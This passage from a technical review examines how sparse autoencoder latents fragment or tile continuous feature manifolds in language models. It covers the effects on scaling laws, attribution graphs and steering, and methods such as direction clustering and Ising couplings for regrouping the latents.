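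In the simplest case, all features are discrete, each with a single direction and a strength of 1. A feature with no latent adds a squared error of 1 whenever it is present. One latent reduces this to the penalty $\lambda$, and a second latent changes nothing. The best dictionary of $N$ latents therefore gives one to each of the $N$ most common features.

If the feature frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank from most to least common, then the frequencies of the features beyond rank $N$ have a sum proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. These features account for all the loss that can still be removed, so the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ towards a constant, which is the total penalty for all the features. A power law like the one for GPT-4 can therefore arise without any manifolds.

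### Two ways for a dictionary to grow

On a manifold, further latents keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues model this by giving every feature the loss $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot help, so one more latent must be worth the same everywhere:

$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

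A feature counts as found once its share reaches one latent. The number of features found depends on whether $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is larger.

| | $\beta > \alpha$ | $\beta < \alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Features found grow as | $N$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Share of latents on the most common feature | shrinks towards zero | stays constant |

If $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, the shares $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$ fall so slowly with rank that rare features together take up most of a large dictionary. Doubling the number of latents then doubles the number of features found. For large $N$, that number is still only about $N(\beta-\alpha)/(1+\beta)$, or a quarter of the latents when $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$.

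If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the shares fall so fast that their sum stays bounded however many features there are. As the dictionary grows, the most common features therefore keep a fixed fraction of its latents, and the number of features found per latent falls towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the number of features found grows as $N^{0.8}$, so making the dictionary ten times as wide yields about 6.3 times as many. A million latents would capture only about 20,000 features, and almost a quarter of the latents would belong to the most common one.

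The competition between a tile and a new feature is easiest to see for one manifold. Suppose that it is present on 10% of tokens and that $\beta = 0.2$. The gain from its 100th tile is about

$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 100^{-1.2} \approx 0.00008.$$

The first latent for a new discrete feature of frequency $p$ gains $p(1-\lambda)$, or roughly $p$ if the penalty is small. The 100th tile therefore gains about as much as the first latent for a feature that occurs once in 12,500 tokens. Any rarer feature gets a latent only after the 100th tile, even though a researcher would learn something new from it.

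The gain from each additional tile shrinks much faster on a circle. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, a circle present on 10% of tokens reaches about the same marginal value at its tenth tile. Its 100th tile is worth no more than a discrete feature that occurs once in 15 million tokens.

Brill tested the allocation rule on simulated clusters, using a predictor that gave each new point nearly the value of its nearest known neighbour. Among 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity among the clusters, the best were close to the predicted optimum. Because Brill set the divisions directly, the experiment tests the mathematics but not whether gradient descent would find the same division.

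### One manifold and 100 million latents

Real activations presumably contain both discrete and continuous features. Michaud and colleagues therefore simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with loss $n^{-\beta}$ when given $n$ latents, and every other feature needed one latent. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a simulated dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

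The rule of equal marginal value gives the same result without a simulation. The dictionary learns about 3 million features when $\beta$ is between 0.05 and 0.1, and about 7 million when $\beta$ is 0.2. Without the manifold, it would have learned 100 million.

The simulation used the best allocation of latents instead of training an autoencoder, and it put the manifold at the top of the frequency ranking. It shows that one common manifold could fill a dictionary if its loss kept falling as slowly as $n^{-0.1}$ over tens of millions of latents.

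Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character count as a curve. The count is present on nearly every token of wrapped text, yet Gurnee and colleagues found only ten latents for it in a dictionary of 10 million. If this curve behaved like the simulated manifold, it would have taken up a large share of the dictionary.

Ten latents may even be fewer than the model predicts for a harmless manifold. When other features are discrete, the value of a new feature falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that of a new tile as $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, so the number of tiles should grow as $N^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the manifold is a curve with $\beta = 2$, a tenfold increase in width should roughly triple the number of tiles. But the character-count ranges stayed similar across dictionary sizes, so training seems to stop adding tiles before reaching the best allocation.

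### How quickly do feature frequencies fall?

Whether real autoencoders are at risk depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither is easy to measure. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they are active and measured the slope on a log-log plot between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000.

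They conclude that $\alpha$ would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if every latent matched one feature. This conflicts with their definition, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$. The measured slopes therefore give $\alpha \approx -0.26$ and $-0.43$. An $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7 would require slopes between −1.5 and −1.7.

The corrected figures make the danger look smaller, but only over the ranks where the slopes stay this shallow. There, rare features are common enough to take up most of the dictionary for any positive $\beta$, so the number of features found would grow in proportion to width. The slopes can't stay shallow at every rank, because the average number of features on a token would then have no limit. The curve must become steeper at some rank, and very wide dictionaries are meant to find the rare features beyond it.

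Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies. Tiling replaces one common feature with many latents that are each active less often, which can flatten part of the curve. Michaud and colleagues point out that absorption and combined features also distort the curve. The slopes therefore don't rule out tiling, but they don't support an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more either.

Another estimate of $\alpha$ comes from the scaling laws of language models. If a larger network improves by learning rarer features, the exponent for its number of parameters might equal $\alpha$. Published values of this exponent include 0.07 and 0.34. Michaud and colleagues call this approach highly speculative, and its result depends on how capacity grows with the number of parameters. Brill considers the possibility that capacity grows in proportion to the length of the activation vector. In that case, 0.34 would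 correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.9, close to the value of 1 that Brill derives for high-dimensional data.

### Which manifolds would be dangerous?

The allocation of latents depends only on the part of the loss that more latents can remove, for which $\beta = 2/D$ at intrinsic dimension $D$. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of roughly 0.05 on hyperspheres in six to eight dimensions. This is below every positive estimate of $\alpha$ above, but it is not the relevant value of $\beta$ because it describes the whole loss.

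The choice of $\beta$ has a large effect in very wide dictionaries. As the number of latents on one manifold grows from 10,000 to 100 million, the benefit of adding another tile falls about 16,000-fold if $\beta$ is 0.05 and about 160,000-fold if it is 0.3. Extending the measured slope to very wide dictionaries would therefore overstate the benefit of tiling.

The rule $2/D$ applies when the loss comes from an L1 penalty or when only the nearest latent is active. If the autoencoder can mix several neighbouring latents without an added penalty, as TopK sometimes can, its error may fall faster. Brill gives similar exponents for networks, at least $2/D$ for a predictor that is constant on each small region and at least $4/D$ for one that is linear there. The table gives the smallest intrinsic dimension at which $\beta$ would be below $\alpha$ in each case.

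| $\alpha$ | Where the value comes from | Dangerous from, if $\beta = 2/D$ | Dangerous from, if $\beta = 4/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | lower language-model exponent | $D = 29$ | $D = 58$ |
| 0.34 | higher language-model exponent | $D = 6$ | $D = 12$ |
| 0.5 | simulation by Michaud and colleagues | $D = 5$ | $D = 9$ |
| 0.7 | their upper estimate from Gemma Scope | $D = 3$ | $D = 6$ |
| 1 | Brill's theory | $D = 3$ | $D = 5$ |

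Weekdays, years and character counts have intrinsic dimension one, and the colour surface in Llama has two. None of these manifolds would distort the scaling law at any of these values of $\alpha$. The twists in the character-count curve should raise the number of useful tiles without changing the exponent, but Michaud and colleagues leave open how such twists affect scaling.

Features with a higher intrinsic dimension may exist, since a network could represent several continuous properties of one object together. If these features can also vary in intensity, autoencoders may stop adding latents early, as they did on the hyperspheres of varying intensity. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against the dangerous regime.

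Manifolds in Llama also seem to take up too few latents to fill a dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues give a ratio for dilution of about ten latents per embedding dimension, so a helix in three dimensions would take up about 30 latents. A thousand such manifolds would use about 30,000 latents, or 3% of a dictionary with a million. But the prompts Bhalla and colleagues used covered only simple quantities, so they could have missed manifolds of higher dimension.

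### Near-duplicate latents

If an autoencoder placed very many latents on a circle, neighbouring decoder directions would be nearly identical. Michaud and colleagues therefore looked for such neighbours in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The typical latent was closer to its nearest neighbour than it would be if directions were random, but few pairs were nearly identical. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

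Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in a dictionary of about 262,000. Each one's nearest neighbour was dead: it did not activate once in over 250 million tokens of text. The pairs were therefore not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the living latents responded to single digits or single letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold and then killed one latent of each pair to reduce the L0 penalty, but they have no firm explanation.

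This is good evidence that no circle in that layer has hundreds of tiles, but much weaker evidence about the higher-dimensional manifolds that could distort the scaling laws, because latents have more room to spread out on them. A cosine similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14°. If latents are scattered at random, each has on average one neighbour within 14° when there are about 13 latents on a circle, 67 on an ordinary sphere, or 30,000 on a sphere of intrinsic dimension six. An entire dictionary of 16,000 latents could therefore tile such a six-dimensional manifold without producing many near-duplicates.

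Michaud and colleagues found a different result in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. They trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 7,680 latents on one of its layers, and a substantial fraction of the latents had very high cosine similarity to another latent. Tiling is a plausible cause, because images contain many continuous properties, such as the angle of an edge.

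A sparse autoencoder can also learn duplicate latents. Two identical latents, each with half the required activation, produce the same reconstruction and L1 penalty as one latent. An L0 penalty, as in Gemma Scope, is twice as large for the pair. The difference between the two results may therefore come from the penalties rather than the models.

Counts from Pythia 160M show how much the design matters. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), autoencoders with about 32 active latents per token had the following numbers of duplicated latents:

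| Design | Duplicated latents |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 247 |
| TopK | 15 |
| BatchTopK | 13 |
| Matryoshka | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 874 |

The ReLU autoencoder had many more duplicates than the TopK designs on the same language model, as expected if an L1 penalty doesn't prevent them. But the matching-pursuit autoencoder, which chooses its active latents one after another, had the most, so an L1 penalty isn't the only cause. For InceptionV1, tuning curves could distinguish tiles from duplicates, since two tiles should peak at slightly different edge angles, while duplicates should respond to the same angles.

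### A wall in the error

The steepness of the scaling law also varies between the layers of a language model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) linked these differences to the geometry of each layer's activations. They used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they estimated how fast the error falls with width when about 50 latents are active.

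They then measured the intrinsic dimension and curvature of each layer's activations, along with two related quantities. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. In layers with higher curvature, the error fell more slowly as width increased.

Geometry and error both change gradually from layer to layer, so they might appear related by chance. Zaher and colleagues therefore left out blocks of layers, along with the layers next to them, and predicted the missing exponents. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in the exponents in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. The best prediction from a layer's depth alone explained 18% in the larger model and was worse than guessing the average in the smaller one.

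In real layers, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and independently chosen curvature. They trained TopK autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Among curved manifolds of dimension seven or more, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast reconstruction error fell as the number of latents grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at 4,096 latents. The autoencoders reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

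Zaher and colleagues interpret the remaining error as a possible geometric wall, because a few latents span a flat subspace and a curved surface bends away from it. The conference abstract of *The Geometric Wall* says that any sparse linear approximation "must leave behind" this residual. The full paper says only that such approximations can leave it, and notes that it is still unknown whether the residual remains at unlimited width.

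For a single manifold, it need not survive, because tiling reduces the effect of curvature: a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. With $n$ latents on a manifold of dimension $D$, each patch has a width proportional to $n^{-1/D}$. A surface of curvature $\kappa$ departs from a flat patch by an amount proportional to $\kappa$ times the square of that width, so the squared error is proportional to

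$$\kappa^2\,n^{-4/D}.$$

In this formula, the intrinsic dimension determines how fast error falls as width grows, and curvature determines how large the error is at a given width. Zaher and colleagues found that dimension and curvature had these same effects in their experiment, so their result can be explained without a permanent error floor.

The evidence for a floor in Gemma is also limited. Most layers have autoencoders of only two widths, and two points can't distinguish a shallow power law from a steeper one that approaches a floor. Only six layers, three in each model, have enough widths to estimate the floor. Within each model, the fitted floor rises with both dimension and curvature, which Zaher and colleagues call suggestive. The widest autoencoders also received only about a quarter of the training they would need under the rule Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, so unfinished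 training could explain part of the flattening.

None of these measurements shows how the latents divide among features. The intrinsic dimension in the six layers, about 15 to 26, describes the whole cloud of activations. It would be a problem for most values of $\alpha$ in the table if it belonged to a single feature, but twenty ordinary features that are present together, each with one direction and a strength that varies independently, also fill twenty dimensions. The curvature measure has a similar problem, because it compares small neighbourhoods of activations with larger ones, which may include tokens with other features.

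A slowly falling error is therefore compatible with both regimes of the allocation model, in which the exponent is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose the exponent is 0.18, as for the GPT-4 autoencoders with 50 active latents. If $\alpha$ is 0.18 and all features are discrete, a dictionary ten times as wide finds ten times as many features. If $\beta$ is 0.18 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, it finds only about six times as many, and the rest of its new latents tile manifolds more finely. The error falls at the same rate in both cases, so distinguishing them requires counting the features found at each width.

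## What does tiling do to circuit analysis and attribution graphs?

Researchers also use latents to trace how a network produces its output, treating them as the parts of a circuit and working out which ones affect which others. When the circuit works with a continuous quantity, tiling splits what could be one part into several and increases the number of connections between parts.

### How an attribution graph is built

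An attribution graph is a diagram of which latents influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for a model's feed-forward layers. For a research model with 18 layers, the best version of this substitute matched the original's next-token prediction on only half of the test prompts.

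For each prompt, they therefore add back whatever the latents failed to reconstruct, as fixed error terms. They also hold the attention patterns and the model's rescaling of activations at their original values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions. An earlier latent $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

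$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later latent $t$, where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is constant for that prompt. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths, and by default keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence. This usually leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group latents with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

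Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information an attention head moved from one token to another. It doesn't show why the head attended to that token, which is the most interesting part for line breaking.

### Line breaking in latents

In the aluminum prompt that Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last line has room for eight more characters, and the continuation " aluminum." needs ten. The most influential latent in the graph activates when the next word would exceed the limit. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a latent for saying "aluminum" and a latent for an approaching line boundary.

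Haiku compares the character count with the line width in attention heads that look back from the current token to the previous newline, where it stores the width. If the current token has activation $x$ and the newline has activation $y$, the head's score for attending to the newline is $x^{\top} W y$, where $W$ is a fixed matrix. Suppose latents reconstruct the two activations as $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j e_j$. The score is then a sum over pairs of latents:

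$$x^{\top} W y = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(d_i^{\top} W e_j\big).$$

When Gurnee and colleagues broke the score down this way, the top latent on the current token was for counts of 35 to 50, and the top latent on the newline was for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Together, such latents make the head attend to the newline, and the head's output then activates the latents for a nearby boundary.

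A character count between 35 and 50 on a line of 40 to 60 characters leaves room for anywhere from 0 to 25 more, so the ranges of one pair of latents aren't enough to determine whether "aluminum" fits. The extra precision has to come from how strongly the latents are active and from the other pairs. With two or three latents active for the character count and two or three for the line width, four to nine pairs contribute at once. If ten latents cover the line width, as ten cover the character count, a full description of the head needs up to 100 weights, one for each pair.

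Tiling complicates attention more than other parts of an attribution graph. If a quantity has three active latents instead of one, a later latent that depends on it has three incoming edges instead of one. An attention score that compares two such quantities has nine terms, one for each pair of latents.

### The same comparison as a rotation

Gurnee and colleagues call these heads boundary heads and found a shorter description of them. The character count and the line width each lie on a curve, and the matrix $W$ rotates one curve so that count $i$ lines up with width $i + \varepsilon$. The head therefore attends most strongly to the newline when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width.

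A circle shows how the two descriptions are related. Let the angle $\theta$ represent the count and $\omega$ the width, and let $W$ rotate one circle by the angle $\varepsilon$. The score is then $\cos(\omega - \theta - \varepsilon)$. With ten evenly spaced latents on each circle, the weight between count latent $i$ and width latent $j$ is

$$d_i^{\top} W e_j = \cos\big(36^\circ\,(j - i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

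The 100 weights take only ten different values, and the single number $\varepsilon$ determines them all. A list of the weights would be correct, but readers would have to find the pattern themselves.

Haiku's curves are more complicated than circles. A linear map between two six-dimensional subspaces has 36 entries, so replacing 100 weights with such a map saves less than a factor of three. Most of the simplification comes from the rule the entries follow. Gurnee and colleagues show that a linear map can slide a curve along itself if the curve combines circles traversed at different speeds, which isn't true of twisted curves in general. Such a combination captures at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the best choice of equally many dimensions. Describing a head by one offset is therefore a good approximation, though it ignores that the ranges widen at larger counts.

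This mechanism requires the extra dimensions. If count and width each lay along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with both instead of peaking near the boundary.

Haiku has boundary heads in several layers, usually in sets of about three with different offsets. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the sum across a set traces a curve in two dimensions, which separates distances that a single head would not. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others must exist to supply this curvature. That prediction supports the geometric description more strongly than its brevity does.

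Geometry also simplifies the final decision of whether to break the line. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. Among the 225 combinations of values from 1 to 15, one flat boundary separates those in which the token fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary ranked a random place with a line break above a random place without one 91% of the time. The dictionary represents the same decision with one family of latents that predict a break and another that suppress it.

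### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of working with so many pieces a complexity tax. Apart from reconstruction error, the latents and the curve describe the same representation, and they consider any true and understandable description a considerable success. But they think someone who stops at the latents understands the mechanism in a needlessly complicated way.

The latents also led the researchers to the mechanism. They had first tried training probes and replacing activations without a graph, and made little progress. They didn't know to distinguish line width from character count, and some of their probes were for a mixture of line width and the token's position. They also didn't expect Haiku to store the line width only on newline tokens. The graph showed both, and the overlapping ranges of the latents made the researchers suspect a curve.

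This is one team's recollection of one project, and the team also develops dictionary methods, so it is weak evidence that latents are generally the better starting point. But the reason they give applies more widely: researchers have to know which variable to vary before they can look for a curve directly, but not before they train a dictionary. Tiling may even have helped, because a latent active only at counts of 35 to 55 makes the variable easier to identify than one active at half of all counts.

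The latents were also slow to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and couldn't tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. They found the differences only when they measured the latents on synthetic text with known line widths. Both this check and the geometric description are hard to carry out for quantities that nobody knows how to vary systematically. For the parts of the circuit that deal with meaning, such as the choice of "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on latents.

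### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also studies Haiku's circuits, and Haiku's method for adding two numbers is a second case in which latents divide up ordered values. Ameisen and colleagues traced the sum 36 + 59 and found parallel paths. In the path that computes the final digit, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that pair of endings, which then activates latents for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the magnitude, with latents for numbers near 30 and near 59 leading to one for sums near 92. The final digit and the estimated magnitude complement each other, since only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5.

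To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations in one group of latents at a time. Reversing the latents for an ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the final-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the latents for an ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments support the claim that the paths are separate, but not an exact account of what each one computes.

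Here too, geometry offers a shorter description. Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle for final digits turns addition into the addition of angles, so one rule covers all 100 pairs of digits. But the network still has to carry out that rule. The cosine of a sum of angles is

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which contains products. An attention score multiplies two activations directly, whereas a transcoder latent applies a threshold to a weighted sum.

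That limits what a latent can detect in one step. Let $f(a, b)$ be a latent's input before the threshold when it receives separate contributions from the two numbers. Then

$$f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9).$$

If the latent has a threshold of zero and is active on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the left side is positive, so the latent must also be active on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums don't end in 5. A latent for "the sum ends in 5" therefore needs intermediate latents that each respond to particular pairs, and the graph contains such latents.

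Haiku's neurons have a similar limitation, so the model may well use intermediate steps of this kind too. If it does, a description in terms of angles would be shorter only because it left out part of the mechanism, and some of the graph's complexity would reflect how the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic ones could be artefacts of a periodic representation. But some important latents, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

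Addition also shows that such latents are hard to label correctly. Ameisen and colleagues could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each latent was active. Before they did, they had thought that a latent for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5, and had struggled to tell apart latents that represent magnitude at different levels of precision.

### What goes wrong on a single prompt

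An attribution graph shows only the latents that are active on its prompt, so a small change in a continuous quantity can change the nodes without changing the mechanism. For example, Haiku has one latent for line character counts of 35 to 55 and another for 45 to 65. Of the two, only the first is active at 40 characters and only the second at 60. A researcher who compared the graphs for these two counts and kept only their common nodes could lose the character count entirely, even though the same heads read the same curve in both.

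Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem when they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and the latents became less general as the transcoder grew. These latents may represent different contexts for the word, in which case they are subtypes rather than tiles. Either way, someone comparing graphs can find different latents for the same word.

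Pruning can cause further losses because it ranks each latent separately. In one of their examples, a graph for a prompt about an acronym, 27 nodes accounted for 70% of the influence, 55 for 80% and 137 for 90%. The 28 nodes between 70% and 80% therefore averaged about 0.36% of the influence each, and the next 82 averaged about 0.12%. Pruning keeps 80% of the influence by default, so the minimum a node needs to stay in this graph is somewhere between those two averages. A single latent with 0.4% would stay, but if four tiles shared that influence equally, each would have 0.1% and pruning would remove them all.

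Haiku has only two or three character-count latents active at a time, so pruning is more likely to remove the weakest of them than the whole set. That would still be misleading, because without the neighbour that narrows down the count, the remaining latent would look like a coarse detector for 35 to 55 characters. The measure of influence can also be too high, because it ignores the signs of the edges. Two tiles with opposite effects on the same latent both count in full, even if they nearly cancel.

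It is unclear how often this happens. On 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent in the real model. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide on average, but that average covers all kinds of latents, and the graphs could be less accurate for tiles.

Grouping latents into supernodes partly solves this problem. If all the character-count latents are in one group, the graphs for 40 and 60 characters look alike again, and the latents' influence adds up. But a group called "position in the line" no longer shows which position, and the comparison with the line width depends on the position. The grouping also takes a lot of manual work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives this work to a language model, but instructs it to leave patterns of grammar and input format ungrouped, which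 could exclude latents for line position.

### Steering with one tile

Researchers often test a latent's role by steering: they raise or lower its activation and observe how the output changes. When latents tile a curve, changing only one of them generally moves the network's activation vector off the curve, to a point the network doesn't produce on its own.

In the earlier example, a point at 15° on a circle has activations of 0.707 for a latent at 0° and 0.366 for one at 45°. Raising the second activation to 1 moves the point to only 27° and increases the feature's intensity from 1 to 1.58. Raising it to 3 moves the point to 37° and increases the intensity to 3.5. However high the second activation goes, the point never reaches 45°, because the first latent is still active. Switching the second latent off moves the point to 0° and lowers the intensity to 0.707, so the feature is still present.

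Bhalla and colleagues use this idea to explain why earlier work often found steering with single latents ineffective or brittle, but they did not test this explanation. Their steering experiments, such as the one on temperatures, moved activations along the curve instead of steering single latents. A direct test would steer the same quantity both ways and compare the results.

Ameisen and colleagues measured weak steering effects, though not on a manifold. In the acronym circuit, reversing the only latent in the group for "say a word with A in second place" hardly changed the output, and they had to push it to minus five times its original activation to see an effect. They attribute this partly to two things, neither of which requires a curve: the group has only one latent, whereas a similar group for D has six, and it affects the output only through other latents.

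Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's character count by swapping average activations instead of editing single tiles. They also had to keep neighbouring tokens consistent, so they set the count on the second-to-last token, "also", six characters lower than the count on the last token, "called".

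## Can the fragments be regrouped, or fragmentation avoided in training?

Researchers have tried to remedy fragmentation by grouping the latents of a trained autoencoder, or by training a different kind of autoencoder whose basic unit has several dimensions. Both methods have recovered known manifolds without using labels for the variable each manifold represents, but both also miss some manifolds or break them apart.

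### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. In the simplest version of their method, they link any two latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and latents connected by a chain of links form a cluster. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.97, so any threshold below that puts all 24 in one cluster, even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

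They then set all latents outside one cluster to zero, decode, and plot the resulting points along their main directions of variation. Besides the weekday circles, this revealed circles for the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The circles usually appear in the second and third directions, because the first mostly reflects intensity.

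Two scores measure how hard each cluster is to split into simpler features, which avoids inspecting every plot by eye. The first is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, taking the lowest value over all rotations of the axes. A score near zero means that some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent. The second is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow straight band. If a feature is really two directions that never occur together, one band can hold at least half of the points. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band holds about 22%.

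When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by multiplying the first score by one minus the second, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. With another way of combining the scores, the months fell to 105th. The scores narrow the search, but someone still has to look through dozens of clusters. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable clusters. There may not be many such features, or most may need more than the two dimensions the tests examine.

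The planes found by clustering also work for interventions. When the researchers moved the weekday to another position in such a plane at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the model's raw score for the new answer exceeded its score for the original answer by 2.01 on average. A circle fitted directly to labelled activations did slightly better, at 2.58. At layer 6, however, the plane from clustering still gave 2.32, while the fitted circle gave no advantage to the new answer.

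Clustering latents by direction depends on the latents tiling the manifold finely. With eight latents evenly spaced on a flat circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71. A threshold above that leaves eight separate clusters, and a threshold below it risks linking unrelated latents. If a few perpendicular latents span a manifold, the method finds no links between them.

### Grouping latents by joint activity

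Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active instead of where they point. They first reduce each latent's activation to a state $s_i$, which is $+1$ if the latent is active and $-1$ if not. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if, with the other latents held fixed, latent $j$ is more likely to be active when latent $i$ is, and negative if it is less likely. If a third latent fully explains why two latents are active together, their coupling is zero even though they are correlated.

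Computing the probabilities exactly would mean summing over every possible combination of states. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the couplings that best predict each latent from the rest, using

$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{all others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-2h_i - 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\,s_j\big)}.$$

A penalty discourages unnecessary couplings. A standard algorithm then finds communities of strongly coupled latents, ignoring the signs of the couplings. The researchers then check whether a few directions account for most of the variation in each community's activations, as they should if the latents represent a manifold.

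They ignore the signs because latents for the same manifold can have positive or negative couplings. If one latent covers only early January and another only July, a date that activates one leaves the other inactive, so their coupling is negative. Latents that span the manifold work as coordinates, and most points need several of them at once, so their coupling is positive. Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose classifying a group by the average sign of its couplings (positive for capture, negative for shattering, mixed for dilution) and by its size, which should be small only for capture.

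The average sign can be misleading for ReLU latents. Suppose four of them span a circle by pointing right, left, up and down. The right and left latents are never active together, nor are the up and down latents. If those two pairs repel and the other four attract, the average sign is only 0.33. Now suppose 24 latents dilute the circle, each active up to 60° to either side. If overlapping pairs attract and all others repel, the average is 0.22, which is almost the same, so only the group's size clearly separates the two cases.

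Repulsion is also hard to detect when a feature is rare. If a circle is present on 1% of tokens and 24 latents tile it without overlap, each latent is active on one token in 2,400. Two unrelated latents that are equally rare would both be active on only one token in about 5.8 million, so it would take tens of millions of tokens to distinguish mutually exclusive tiles from unrelated latents. Overlapping tiles are easier to find because they are active together far more often than they would be by chance.

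The method worked well on the benchmark of 48 artificial manifolds, where each manifold appears in one sample out of twelve. Decoding the recovered groups reproduced the shapes of all eight kinds of manifold.

### Comparing five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared cosine similarity and Ising couplings with three other measures on Llama's manifolds for colours, weekdays and temperatures:

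| Measure | What it compares | Separated the manifolds? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | decoder directions | no |
| Pearson correlation | strengths of activation | no |
| Pointwise mutual information | joint activity relative to chance | less cleanly than the best two |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one latent is active when the other is | yes |
| Ising coupling | joint activity, given all other latents | yes |

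The test used only nine latents, three per manifold, which form 36 pairs, nine of them within the same manifold. The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Bhalla and colleagues would have favoured latents with dissimilar directions if they chose them as in their measure of capture, where each new latent has to explain what the earlier ones left over.

Conditional co-activation gives a score of zero both to tiles that exclude each other and to unrelated latents. Since it grouped the latents correctly, those within each group must often have been active together, as one would expect from dilution.

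Bhalla and colleagues then ran the whole Ising procedure, without labels, on a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents. It recovered manifolds they already knew about, for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They could see a manifold's shape best by projecting the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions. Plotting the latents' own activations was less faithful.

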